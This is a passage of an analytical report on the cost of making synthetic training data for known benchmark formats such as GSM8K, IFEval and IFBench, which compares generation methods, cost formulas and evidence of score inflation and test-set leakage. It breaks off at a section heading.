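# The marginal cost of synthetic training data made for known AI test formats

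## Test formats, targeted training data and how the cost is counted

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used for comparing AI models. Developers usually report several benchmarks together as a suite, and each benchmark in the suite is called a component. The items may be secret, but the public usually knows their form, subject, answer type and scoring, because readers would learn very little from a score on a test that nobody can describe. In this report, "test format" means what the public knows about the items.

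A developer who knows a test's format can use a model or a program to generate thousands of training examples that match it, called targeted synthetic data. Training on them can raise a model's score even if the developer has never seen a test item. The cost of this data matters when interpreting benchmark scores, because if a ten-point gain costs $20, it is weak evidence that the model has become more capable in general. The cost varies a lot between kinds of test, so comparing them requires a common way of counting it.

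### One problem, three variants

Take an invented problem in the style of a primary-school arithmetic test:

> A library lends out 36 books on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. On Wednesday, 9 of those books come back. How many are still out?

The answer is 36 + 18 − 9 = 45. The format is a short story about everyday quantities, a few steps of arithmetic, and a single number that a program can compare with the right one. Chan, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, sorted the ways of making training data from such a problem into three. Applied to the library problem, they could give:

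- Answer augmentation, which keeps the question and adds another worked solution: "Tuesday's loans are 36 ÷ 2 = 18, so 54 books went out. Take away the 9 that came back and 45 remain."
- Question rephrasing, which keeps the numbers and the answer but changes the wording: "Readers borrowed 36 books on Monday and 50% of that number on Tuesday. By Wednesday evening 9 of these books were back on the shelf. How many do readers still have?"
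- A new question, with its own reasoning and its own answer: "A bakery bakes 8 trays of 15 rolls, keeps 12 rolls for its staff and sells the rest in bags of 6. How many bags can it fill?" (The answer is 18.)

The bakery problem is the only one that copies just the format. If the library problem were a test item, answer augmentation would put that item into the training data. The rephrased version would be a semantic duplicate, a training item worded differently from a test item but solved by the same reasoning. But developers don't need to start from a test item. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, has a separate public training set, and Chan and colleagues used its 7,500 problems as their seeds.

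A teacher model writes the synthetic examples or solves them. Chan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for both jobs, and their student model was the much smaller Llama 2 7B Chat. They trained the student by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model is trained further to imitate example answers. For tasks that take many steps, such as using a website, the model imitates a trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of an agent's observations and actions on one task. The main alternative is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and training updates it according to a score. The cost per task is then of a different order. RL requires a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an example or answer is correct. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't require one, but developers often use one to remove bad examples.

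### Benchmaxxing and test-set leakage

People often run together two quite different complaints about a high score. One is that the developer optimized the model for the benchmark without training on its test items, which is benchmaxxing. The other is test-set leakage, where the benchmark's own items got into the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a paper from Xinxu AI and the research group GAIR, separates them in a three-way table. Its first column describes plain benchmarking on held-out items, which is how a score comes about after ordinary training. Slightly reworded, the table runs:

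| | Ordinary training | Benchmaxxing | Test-set leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to the benchmark | The developer tests on held-out items | The developer optimizes for this benchmark | Test items enter training |
| Test items in the training data | No | No, but data of the same kind | Yes: questions, reference answers or hidden tests |
| Evidence | The score holds on fresh or altered items | A high score that does not carry over to fresh or altered items | Exact reproduction of test items absent from the prompt |

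The paper's experiment looked for direct evidence of leakage. It gave four public base models (models that have had only their first, general stage of training) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other GSM8K test questions with their correct final answers, eventually reproducing 80.1% of the test set. The other three models reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%. When every reproduced item was marked wrong, ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.21 to 17.21. The lower score doesn't show how ERNIE would have done without leakage, since it might have solved many of those items anyway. A low reproduction rate doesn't rule out leakage, because the probe only detects what a model happens to recite word for word.

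Benchmaxxing leaves weaker evidence. For a test called MaxxBench, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 known software tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated their comparison of scores on the original and altered tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Such drops would be expected if developers had trained for the familiar tasks, but they could also be partly due to the altered tasks being harder.

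The table's middle column defines benchmaxxing by what the developer did but identifies it by a gain that fails to carry over to other tests, and one can occur without the other. For example, a student that practises on 10,000 bakery problems may get better at arithmetic in general. The part of a gain that also appears on different tests of the same ability is transfer, which has to be measured separately for each kind of test.

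The distinction also affects cost. A developer who trains on a public test file pays nothing to generate data, while one who avoids the test items has to pay to make or buy substitutes.

### A formula for the cost

"Marginal cost" can mean two things here. The marginal cost of an example is the cost of one more usable training example in a format already set up. The marginal cost of a component is the extra cost of targeting one more benchmark, given what the developer has already built. An example can cost a fraction of a cent while a component costs thousands of dollars, for instance when the new benchmark needs its own software environments and verifier.

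For a single format, the total cost is

C = F + n[(g + v)/y + t]

where:

- F is the set-up cost: writing prompts, building a verifier, finding a recipe that works.
- n is the number of usable examples.
- g is the cost of generating one candidate, and v the cost of checking it.
- y is the yield, the share of generated candidates that survive checking.
- t is the cost of training on one example.

The costs of generating and checking are divided by y because a developer also pays for the candidates that are rejected. Each usable example takes two candidates on average at a yield of 50%, and twenty at 5%. Training cost is not divided by y because the student trains only on accepted examples. The whole bracket is the marginal cost of an example. The marginal cost of a component is all of C for the new benchmark, minus whatever earlier work already covers (how this adds up over a suite is a separate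 problem).

In the first case, a developer wants 10,000 usable word problems and expects a 50% yield, so the teacher has to generate 20,000 candidates. If each candidate, including its question and solution, is 500 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text), the total is 10 million output tokens. At $2 per million, generation costs $20, or $0.002 per usable example. This calculation sets F, v and t to zero.

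The $2 is an assumption, but it matches the price per million output tokens that OpenAI's *Pricing* listed for gpt-5-mini in September 2026. Batch jobs, where the customer accepts a delay, were half that price. Prices for newer teacher models vary widely. In the table, the GPT-6 Luna price comes from Libnanews' *Costs of AI*, which gives official rates as of 10 November 2026. The DeepSeek price comes from Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud vendor, and the rest come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

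| Teacher model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the 10 million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $5 | Libnanews |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.60 | $6 | Yotta Labs |
| Qwen4-Max | $4.50 | $45 | TecAdmin |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $100 | TecAdmin |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $400 | TecAdmin |

With a current cheap teacher, the $20 becomes $5, but that figure will change too. OpenAI's Luna models cost $6 per million output tokens in late June 2026, $1.20 at the end of July and $0.50 on 22 September, according to the timeline in Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. At those prices, the same batch of problems would have cost $60, then $12, then $5. Any dollar figure for synthetic data therefore needs a date, and the number of tokens behind it stays useful for longer.

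A low price per token also doesn't guarantee a low price per usable example. If GPT-6 Luna's yield were 12.5% and the $2 teacher's were 50%, the two would cost the same per usable example. Weak models can also harm the student in ways the yield doesn't measure. When Chan and colleagues used Llama 2 7B instead of stronger models to write new questions, but kept the strong teacher for the answers, the student's GSM8K accuracy at 10,000 examples dropped by about 15%. Using the weak model to rephrase questions did no significant harm.

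In the same experiments, with the strong model writing new questions from all 7,500 seeds, 10,000 examples raised the student's GSM8K score from 15.0% to 53.1%. The student reached 27.8% with 1,000 examples and 68.2% with 100,000, while the teacher scored 94.6%. At $0.002 an example, each percentage point gained between 1,000 and 10,000 examples cost about $0.70, and each point between 10,000 and 100,000 cost about $12. These models are old and small, and a current one would start far higher and have less to gain, but the pattern of diminishing returns is probably more general. The formula treats all n examples as equally useful, so it works for calculating the total cost but not for predicting a score.

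Chan and colleagues count an augmented answer as one query to a model, and a rephrased or new question as two, since a model has to write the question and then answer it. Augmented answers therefore take half as many queries, but they stop helping sooner. With only 100 seeds, the student reached 32.1% after training on 100,000 augmented answers and 53.5% after training on the same number of new questions.

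### What the $20 leaves out

The estimate omits some small costs. For example, providers also bill for the prompt, so 1,000 tokens of instructions and examples with each request would add $5 at gpt-5-mini's input price. Longer answers could add much more. If a teacher model reasons for 5,000 tokens where the estimate allowed 500, and the provider bills all of it as output, the cost rises from $20 to $200.

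Checking costs almost nothing if a program can recompute the answer. If a second model solves every candidate at the same length and price, v equals g and the $20 becomes $40. A person who spends one minute on each of 20,000 candidates, at an assumed $30 an hour, costs $10,000, far more than everything else. Checking also may not be worth its price. For example, in a test on database queries, Chan and colleagues' teacher got about 10% of the instructions wrong, but filtering out its wrong answers did not significantly improve the student. A developer who relies on such a result can skip the check, keep every candidate and pay $10 for 10,000 examples.

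Training compute is easy to overlook because it is billed separately from data generation. Chan and colleagues ran three passes over their data. At three passes, 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each come to 15 million training tokens, which would cost $75 for GPT-4.1 mini or $375 for GPT-4.1 at OpenAI's listed fine-tuning prices, if each pass is billed in full. Even for the smaller model, training costs several times as much as generation. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and has closed it to new users, so these prices are only a reference point.

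The cost also includes recipes that didn't work. Before their main experiments, Chan and colleagues searched over learning rates and batch sizes, tried different sampling settings, compared two teachers and adjusted their prompts until the output resembled the originals. They then reported 63 student scores for GSM8K alone, across methods, seed sets and amounts of data, ranging from 25.9% to 68.2%. Their purpose was to compare methods, but a developer looking for the best recipe would run a similar grid and keep only the best one. At $0.002 an example, making all 63 training sets from scratch would cost about $3,500, compared with $200 for the winning set.

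Staff time is probably the largest item for a format this simple. One engineer working a 40-hour week at an assumed $100 an hour adds $4,000 to F. This raises the average cost of the 10,000 examples from $0.002 to about $0.40 each but doesn't change the marginal cost. Both the average and marginal costs are correct, but quoting only one can make the same project look about 200 times cheaper or more expensive.

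Finally, if a provider's licence terms bar customers from training other models on its output, a developer who respects those terms has to use another teacher model, even if the first is cheaper. Developers commonly avoid this restriction by running an open-weight model on their own machines, provided its licence allows the use. In that case, g depends on the price of processor hours instead of a provider's list price.

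## Grade-school arithmetic word problems

The library and bakery problems above imitate GSM8K. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced this benchmark. People wrote all of its 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve and comes with a worked solution in ordinary sentences.

In one of the sample problems in Cobbe and colleagues' paper, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. The published answer is that 11 are left, but 36 − 9 − 8 − 5 is 14. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems in their dataset contain errors this serious, and this seems to be one of them.

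Cobbe and colleagues guessed that the largest GPT-3 model would need at least 100 times as much data as the training set held, or about 750,000 problems, to solve 80% of the test. The extra problems would also need worked solutions, because a smaller GPT-3 model's score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when the researchers trained it to give only the final answer. The text therefore accounts for most of the cost of a synthetic word problem, unless a program can fill it in.

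### Problems from a template

A template turns one problem into many. For the library problem, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Replace the details with slots: "A {lender} lends out {a} {items} on {day 1} and half as many on {day 2}. On {day 3}, {c} of those {items} come back. How many are still out?"
2. Write the answer as a formula, a + a/2 − c, and put the same slots into the worked solution.
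3. Set limits that keep the story sensible. Here a has to be even, because nobody borrows half a book, and c has to be smaller than the number of items lent.
4. Let a program draw the values. With a toy library, board games, Thursday to Saturday, a = 48 and c = 7, the answer is 48 + 24 − 7 = 65.

This one template gives 45 × 8 × 20 × 5 = 36,000 different problems if a is any even number from 10 to 98, c is any whole number from 2 to 9, and the program chooses among 20 pairs of lenders and items and 5 runs of consecutive days. Wider ranges give as many problems as a developer needs. The program computes every answer, so the developer doesn't need a teacher model or a separate check, and the yield is 100%.

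The drawback is that all 36,000 problems have the same solution with different numbers. Cobbe and colleagues avoided problems that share a template or differ only in superficial details, so any one template will match very few test items. A developer would need hundreds of templates. If each takes an engineer 10 minutes at the $100 an hour used earlier, 500 templates would cost about $8,300. A teacher model could write them for much less, though someone would have to check that each formula fits its story.

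### Problems from a teacher model

Most published work has used a teacher model to write the problems directly. *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang et al., 2023) started from the public training problems of GSM8K and of MATH, a harder benchmark of competition problems. GPT-3.5-Turbo made 395,000 examples from them, including 240,000 from GSM8K. A third of the GSM8K examples were new solutions to unchanged questions, and another third were rephrased questions. The rest were backward questions, which give the original answer and ask for one of the original numbers. A backward version of the library problem would be: "A library lends out x books on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. On Wednesday, 9 of those books come back, and 45 are still out. What is x?"

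All of these variants have a known answer, so a program can discard the wrong solutions. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 76.3% of the rephrased questions, compared with 80.7% of the originals, so about one rephrased candidate in four would fail the check. After training on the full dataset, Llama 2 7B scored 66.5% on GSM8K, up from 14.6%. If every candidate took 500 tokens at $2 per million tokens and 76.3% passed the check, the GSM8K part would have cost about $315, or $1.31 per thousand examples. This estimate leaves out the prompts and the separate requests that rewrote the questions.

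In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) made far more data and checked it less. In each prompt, they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo one training problem and asked for ten similar ones, each with a Python program that computes the answer. About a third of the dataset came from problems with irrelevant information added to the story. They removed questions that were very short or had no numbers, and programs that didn't run, but never checked whether the answers were right. They considered keeping only problems on which GPT-3.5-Turbo's repeated solutions agreed, but it was only consistent on easy problems, so this filter would have removed the useful ones.

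TinyGSM contains 12.3 million problems, or 1.8 billion tokens, and its published cost was about $3,600. That is $0.29 per thousand problems, about a seventh of the $2 per thousand in the invented case above. The cost is lower because TinyGSM's problems average only 146 tokens, and because the $3,600 seems to cover only the finished dataset, not the prompts and rejected candidates.

Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 44.6% before training on TinyGSM and 68.2% after. The last third of the data, worth about $1,200, added very little. Liu and colleagues gained more than that by training a second model on the original GSM8K training set to pick the best of many attempts at each question. This verifier raised the score to 81.5%, above the teacher's 77.4%, but required 48 attempts per test question.

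TinyGSM also reports a check for copied test items, which it acknowledges can't catch paraphrases. Out of 11 million unique questions, 22 shared a run of 13 words with the test set, ignoring numbers and punctuation. In a robustness test, the 1.3-billion-parameter model and its verifier scored 75.6% on SVAMP, a separate set of arithmetic problems. This shows that the system could do other word problems, but not how much of that ability came from the TinyGSM data.

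Ding, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing LLM Reasoning Capability via Scalable Question Synthesis from Scratch*, replaced the commercial teacher with smaller models that anyone can run. Their method, ScaleQuest, has four stages:

- They trained two maths models on about 15,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH, without the solutions, so that the models would write new questions when given only an opening marker.
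- They had another model improve 10,000 of the new questions, then trained the question writers to prefer the improved versions.
- They generated 2 million questions and filtered out the ones that were not in English, made no sense or were too easy.
- They generated five solutions per question and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest.

ScaleQuest's final dataset had 1 million pairs. Llama 3 8B scored 87.9% on GSM8K after training on it, compared with 77.3% after training on MetaMath's data. The benefits also extended well beyond GSM8K. On OlympiadBench, a much harder test, the model scored 25.3% with ScaleQuest's data and 5.5% with MetaMath's. ScaleQuest covers a wider range of maths than GSM8K, so it is only partly targeted data in this report's sense.

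ScaleQuest's token count gives a rough estimate of its cost. Two million questions of 100 tokens and five million solutions of 400 tokens make 2.2 billion tokens. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per second on a processor rented for $2 an hour, generating them would cost about $610, or $0.61 per thousand finished pairs. Filtering, scoring and training the question-writing models would add to this.

Comparing these projects' headline scores is risky because their student and teacher models differ. For this reason, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues compared ten strategies for synthesising maths data within a common framework in *FLAMES*. Ding and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, using the same model to answer questions from several datasets and the same filter to select the answers. Students then scored 84.5% on GSM8K when trained on the MetaMath questions and 89.5% when trained on the ScaleQuest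 questions. Much of the gap between older and newer datasets may therefore come from better answers rather than better questions.

### Later work on the same problems

GSM8K was no longer a hard test for the strongest models by 2023, when Liu and colleagues measured GPT-4 at 97.0%. The benchmark remains useful for small models and for experiments on training data, and more recent work has mostly used it for these purposes.

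*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to rewrite GSM8K training problems into structurally similar ones, then trained models on the new problems. It reports that the more diverse synthetic datasets tended to produce better models. This fits Chan and colleagues' earlier result that 100 seed problems stop yielding useful data sooner than 7,500 do.

DatologyAI's *Math Data Hurt Coding* describes an automated agent that sampled seven solutions for each of 600 GSM8K training problems and kept at most two correct ones per problem. It kept 1,117 of the 4,200 candidates, a yield of 27%. Most of the loss came from the two-per-problem limit, which capped the total at 1,200. The company wanted to improve the model's coding and used GSM8K because it was a convenient source of questions with known answers, so training on GSM8K-like data is not always an attempt to raise the GSM8K score.

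Exposure to the public training problems also seems common. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) looked for signs of it in Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2. For GSM8K, one of its two detection methods flagged every family except Gemma 3. The evidence is only suggestive, because the developers haven't fully disclosed their training data. Using a public training set breaks no rule, but it means a base model assumed to be new to the format may already have been trained on it.

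### The Spiky Intelligence experiment

In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues directly studied how much of the improvement from such practice is specific to the benchmark. In controlled experiments with models of several sizes, they compared training on synthetic data close to a benchmark with training on the benchmark's test set. The synthetic data could inflate scores as much as the test set itself.

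They measured inflation with what they call the Inflation Score. It needs a held-out set, which is a second test of the same ability that the training data did not target. Let B be accuracy on the benchmark and H accuracy on the held-out set, with 0 for a model trained without the added data and 1 for a model trained with it. Then

Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

Suppose a model without the added data gets 40% on the benchmark and 38% on the held-out set, and a model with it gets 70% and 50%. The gap grows from 2 points to 20, so the Inflation Score is 18. Rearranging the formula gives (B₁ − B₀) − (H₁ − H₀), or 30 − 12, which is the benchmark gain minus the held-out gain. The score's reliability depends on the held-out set. If the held-out problems are harder, or if their answers come in an unfamiliar format, a real improvement in arithmetic could look like inflation.

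To test transfer further, Thankaraj and colleagues rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which keeps the structure of each solution but changes the surface context. A similar rewrite of the library problem might use the same arithmetic for a plant that ships 36 pumps in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, then takes 9 back. Models trained on the benchmark-like data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had learned shortcuts specific to the benchmark rather than robust reasoning.

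The drop in score from original to rewritten problems could understate the undeserved gain. In experiments that deliberately leaked test items, *CleanScore* (2026) found that a substantial share of the resulting gain carried over to paraphrases of the same items, so comparing originals with rewrites misses that share. If something similar happens with Factory-GSM, a model could keep part of an undeserved gain on rewritten problems because the solution structure is still familiar.

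Thankaraj and colleagues also tried to detect this kind of training from the data by comparing gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's parameters. Two problems on different subjects can have similar gradients if they teach the model similar things. The usual check is to search the training data for runs of words shared with test items, as Liu and colleagues did for TinyGSM. Another method compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and removes training examples that lie too close to test items. Gradient similarity worked better than embeddings but was imperfect.

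Gradients also reflect the form of the data, which may make detection harder. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) compared synthetic question-and-answer sets made from two unrelated collections of documents and found gradient similarities of at least 0.94, where 1 would be identical. The similarity between questions and ordinary documents made from the same collection was no more than 0.26. A detector would have to distinguish GSM8K practice from other question-and-answer training, or it would flag a lot of data that wasn't made for the test.

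Thankaraj and colleagues also audited 46 open-weight models and found patterns similar to those in their experiment. The audit is weaker evidence about causes than the experiment, in which they controlled the training data. Their abstract gives the direction of all these results but not their size, so it can't be used to calculate the cost per inflated point. But if similar problems inflate a score as much as the test items do, a developer can avoid test-set leakage and still get the same benchmark score for the cost of a few thousand synthetic examples.

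### Earlier checks with fresh problems

Two tests from 2024 had already raised doubts about GSM8K scores. For one of them, GSM1k, human annotators wrote new problems with a similar distribution of difficulty, without using language models. Models scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, according to the summary in *SHELF* (2026). New problems are a good check on memorisation, but a lower score doesn't show whether a model had trained on the test items themselves or on similar problems.

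Tom's Guide's *AI models are getting better at grade school math* reported that the GSM1k researchers found many of the most overfitted models could still solve problems they had never encountered. The researchers therefore didn't conclude that these models were unable to reason. The models' scores were inflated but reflected some real ability.

GSM-Symbolic, from researchers at Apple, used templates for testing instead of training. It turned GSM8K questions into templates like the one above and filled them with new names and numbers. Models generally did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. These drops are hard to explain if a model has learned the method behind a problem, though larger or more awkward numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

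### Gains from text that targets nothing

*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain in GSM8K scores that cannot be explained by the training data's resemblance to GSM8K problems. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, only the marker that opens a text and let it generate freely, without a question, a teacher or a verifier. They removed samples that shared a run of eight words with any test item, then trained the same model on about 5 million tokens of its own output. Its GSM8K score rose, while training on the same amount of ordinary public text left the score flat or lowered it.

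Some of the generated text might have resembled GSM8K by accident, so the researchers computed each sample's embedding similarity to the closest GSM8K item and split the samples at 0.35, below which texts are generally unrelated. They trained separate models on the two groups. The learning curves were nearly indistinguishable, so resemblance to the benchmark, at least by this measure, did not explain the gain.

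Alemohammad and colleagues think that the training brings out abilities the model already has. Text from the larger Qwen2.5-7B helped the student less than its own text did, and text from Qwen3-8B, which is more capable but had different training, helped even less. When they repeated the procedure with LLaMA-3.2-1B, its GSM8K score didn't improve. Prior practice on GSM8K doesn't obviously explain this difference, since the audit in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* flagged both Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, though it didn't cover Qwen2.5.

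Scores from before and after training are weak evidence on their own that targeted data caused a gain. If a developer trains a recent Qwen model on 5,000 bakery problems and its score rises, training on unrelated text the model wrote itself might have produced some of the same gain. A proper control would train the same model on the same amount of untargeted text that suits it. The difference between the two scores would then measure the effect of targeting.

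But targeting does seem to have an effect of its own. In the split experiment, training on text sampled with a lot of randomness raised the GSM8K score sharply at first, but the score then fell back towards where it started. More self-generated text also brought little additional stable benefit, whereas the student in the experiments by Chan and colleagues kept improving up to 100,000 new questions. A general warming-up effect seems unlikely to explain that continued improvement.

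The similarity measure is also questionable. Liu and colleagues had considered embeddings for checking TinyGSM and found that they mostly reflected a problem's topic rather than its structure. A passage that works out a train timetable could differ in topic from every GSM8K item and still use the same arithmetic. The split at 0.35 rules out near-copies as a simple explanation, but both groups could still have contained useful practice.

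This objection applies less to the Inflation Score than to a plain before-and-after comparison. If training only brings out an ability the model already had, accuracy should also rise on the held-out set, and the two gains cancel. The self-generated text result therefore casts doubt on how much of a total gain comes from targeting, but much less on the finding that targeted data can produce gains specific to one benchmark.

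### Cost per thousand problems

The table compares the methods on a common scale. All figures exclude the cost of staff time and of training the student model, unless the table lists them separately. The estimates use the assumptions stated above.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Template filled in by a program | Under $0.01, plus about $17 of staff time for each template | Estimate |
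| Teacher rewrites problems, program checks answers (MetaMath) | $1.31 | Estimate at $2 per million tokens |
| Teacher invents similar problems, no check for correct answers (TinyGSM) | $0.29 | Published total from Liu and colleagues |
| Small models write, filter and solve questions (ScaleQuest) | $0.61 | Estimate for rented processors |
| Model's own free text | At most $0.30 per 1,000 samples, plus about $8 per training run | Estimate, using 4 processor-hours of training reported by Alemohammad and colleagues |

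The free text doesn't consist of problems, so that row counts samples of up to 1,024 tokens.

*Task-Aware LLM Routing with Multi-Level Task-Profile-Guided Data Synthesis for Cold-Start Scenarios* (2026) reports a cost in the same range, about $14.34 for 17,880 question-and-answer pairs from GPT-4.1, or $0.80 per thousand. These were varied questions for training a system that assigns requests to models, not word problems. The paper puts the cost of human annotation at over $6,000, more than 400 times as much, even with wages of only $30 for an eight-hour day.

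At GPT-6 Luna's $0.50 per million tokens, TinyGSM's 1.8 billion tokens would cost $900, or $0.07 per thousand problems, instead of $3,600. The MetaMath estimate would fall to $0.33. At these prices, writing one template by hand costs as much as generating tens of thousands of problems with a teacher model.

TinyGSM's problems were the cheapest to make, but its gains cost more than MetaMath's. At the original prices, TinyGSM cost about $150 for each percentage point it added to Phi-1.5's score without a verifier. The GSM8K part of MetaMath cost about $6 for each point it added to Llama 2 7B's score, or perhaps $20 if the competition problems in the same training mix are included. Points were probably easier to gain with Llama 2 7B because it is larger and started 30 points lower, but TinyGSM also used about 50 times as many GSM8K-style examples.

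## Instructions that a program can check

People often attach demands to a request, such as a word limit or a keyword that the answer must include. IFEval tests whether models meet demands of this sort, limited to ones that a program can check. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced it with 541 prompts, each containing one to three demands. The demands come from a list of 25 types, which the paper prints in full. An invented prompt in this format could read:

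> Write a notice telling readers that the library will close early on Friday. Answer with at least 40 words, use the word "returns" twice and do not use any commas.

A few lines of Python can mark the answer:

```python
def passes(answer):
    words = answer.lower().split()
    return (len(words) >= 40
            and words.count("returns") == 2
            and "," not in answer)
```

This verifier needs no reference answer, because any text that meets the three demands passes. It is slightly too strict, since it doesn't count "returns." with a full stop attached. Zhou and colleagues had similar problems with bold type and opening pleasantries, so they also report a loose score, which accepts an answer if it passes after the program removes such material. In late 2023, GPT-4 met every demand in 76.9% of prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one.

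### The cost of the prompts

Combining 25 types of instruction up to three at a time gives 25 single instructions, 300 pairs and 2,300 triples, or 2,625 combinations. Attaching each of them to 1,000 different requests makes about 2.6 million prompts, before the program changes any keyword, number or wording. Some combinations are impossible, such as all capitals with all lower case, but a program can skip them if it has a list of conflicts.

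The 25 instruction types cover every item in IFEval, and Zhou and colleagues released their code, so generating and checking examples costs almost nothing and set-up costs little. Word-problem templates are just as cheap to fill in, but a developer has to guess which ones resemble the test.

Supervised fine-tuning would also require good answers, which cost more. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, had five models answer prompts with up to five demands each. An answer was usable if it met every demand. The best model, Qwen-72B, managed this in 26% of cases, and Llama 3 8B in 6%. If an answer takes 500 tokens at $2 per million, each usable one costs about $0.004 from Qwen-72B and $0.017 from Llama 3 8B. Most of the usable answers were also to easy prompts, with 54% responding to a single demand and only 2% to five.

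RL avoids this expense because it doesn't need example answers. It also suits the task. When *VerIF* (2025) gave two models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt instead of one, the share of prompts with at least one passing answer rose by over 20%. The models could already follow many of the instructions some of the time, so RL probably only had to make them more reliable.

### Tülu 3 and a one-day training run

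*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) presents the data and code for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The data for precise instruction following includes example answers for fine-tuning, pairs of better and worse answers for preference training, and, for RL, prompts that include IFEval's demands.

The 8B model scored 72.8% on IFEval after fine-tuning, 81.1% after preference training and 82.4% after RL, which also covered maths. Training on synthetic data that targets this skill was already common. Pyatkin and colleagues report that developers who describe how they improved the skill cite such data most often. They also report that Nvidia made it for Nemotron-4 340B by combining synthetic requests with IFEval's own instruction types.

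Pyatkin and colleagues then put much more weight on RL. Their recipe works as follows:

1. Draw a request at random from Tülu 3's public fine-tuning data.
2. Append one or more demands from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new types, leaving out contradictory combinations.
3. Have the model write 16 answers, and reward each according to the demands it meets.
4. Update the model and repeat, for about 2,000 steps.

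Most of the paper's experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and a run took about a day on eight processors. At the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier, a run cost about $384. The recipe raised the IFEval score of the 8B Tülu model, taken before its own RL stage, from 81.1% to 92.2%, at about $35 per percentage point. This excludes staff time and the paper's other runs, which varied the number of demands, their types and the training method.

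The largest remaining set-up cost is writing verifiers for new types of instruction, and *Rufus-Air* (2026) automates that too. Its teacher model combined two to six requirements per prompt from a hand-written pool and wrote a Python function to check each one. This saves an engineer's time, but a mistake in one function would reward wrong answers throughout training.

### IFBench and the gap between the scores

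Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that high IFEval scores partly reflected models' familiarity with its 25 instruction types. To test this, they built IFBench, which has 58 new types. They collected some by asking people which instructions they had tried on language models, and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only instructions that a short Python function could check, and included difficult ones. One requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and another requires words that alternate between odd and even numbers of syllables.

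IFBench's 300 prompts pair the demands with unpublished requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. People checked that each pairing made sense. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) counts 256 prompts with one demand and 44 with two, so the number of demands doesn't explain why IFBench's prompts are harder.

Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Many models passed 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters, but GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench. The finished 8B Tülu model scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

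Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models overfit to IFEval. But they chose IFBench's demands partly for their difficulty, so even a model trained for neither test would probably do worse on IFBench. Tülu's training history gives this objection some support. Between the end of fine-tuning and the final model, its score rose by 9.6 points on IFEval and 8.2 on IFBench, so the gap between the two scores, already 52 points after fine-tuning, barely grew. This doesn't rule out overfitting, since the fine-tuning data already included instruction-following examples.

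Another of their experiments gives better evidence for overfitting, because it keeps the test the same. They trained models on IFEval's instruction types but changed the numbers, for example setting a maximum of between 20 and 40 sentences in training when the test's maximum was between 1 and 20. These models consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as training on the original range, or better. So part of an IFEval gain depends on details as small as the numbers in the prompt, though this can't explain a gap of 50 points.

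Newer models have closed much of the gap. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 ranked first with 83.3% on *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by the independent evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The highest IFEval score that the aggregator LLM Stats listed in June was 95.0%, for Qwen3.5-27B. These are different models, so the 12-point difference is only a rough indication of the remaining gap.

General capability doesn't fully explain who does well on IFBench. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, now called Ai2, reported scores of 82.9% for Grok 4.20 and 75.9% for GPT-5.5, but only 54.3% to 58.6% for the leading Claude models. One of these, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis's general index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis thinks IFBench has lasted longer than most tests partly because its demands are so varied. But its 58 instruction types and their verifiers have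 been public since 2025, so developers can target them the same way as the original 25.

### Training on more types of demand

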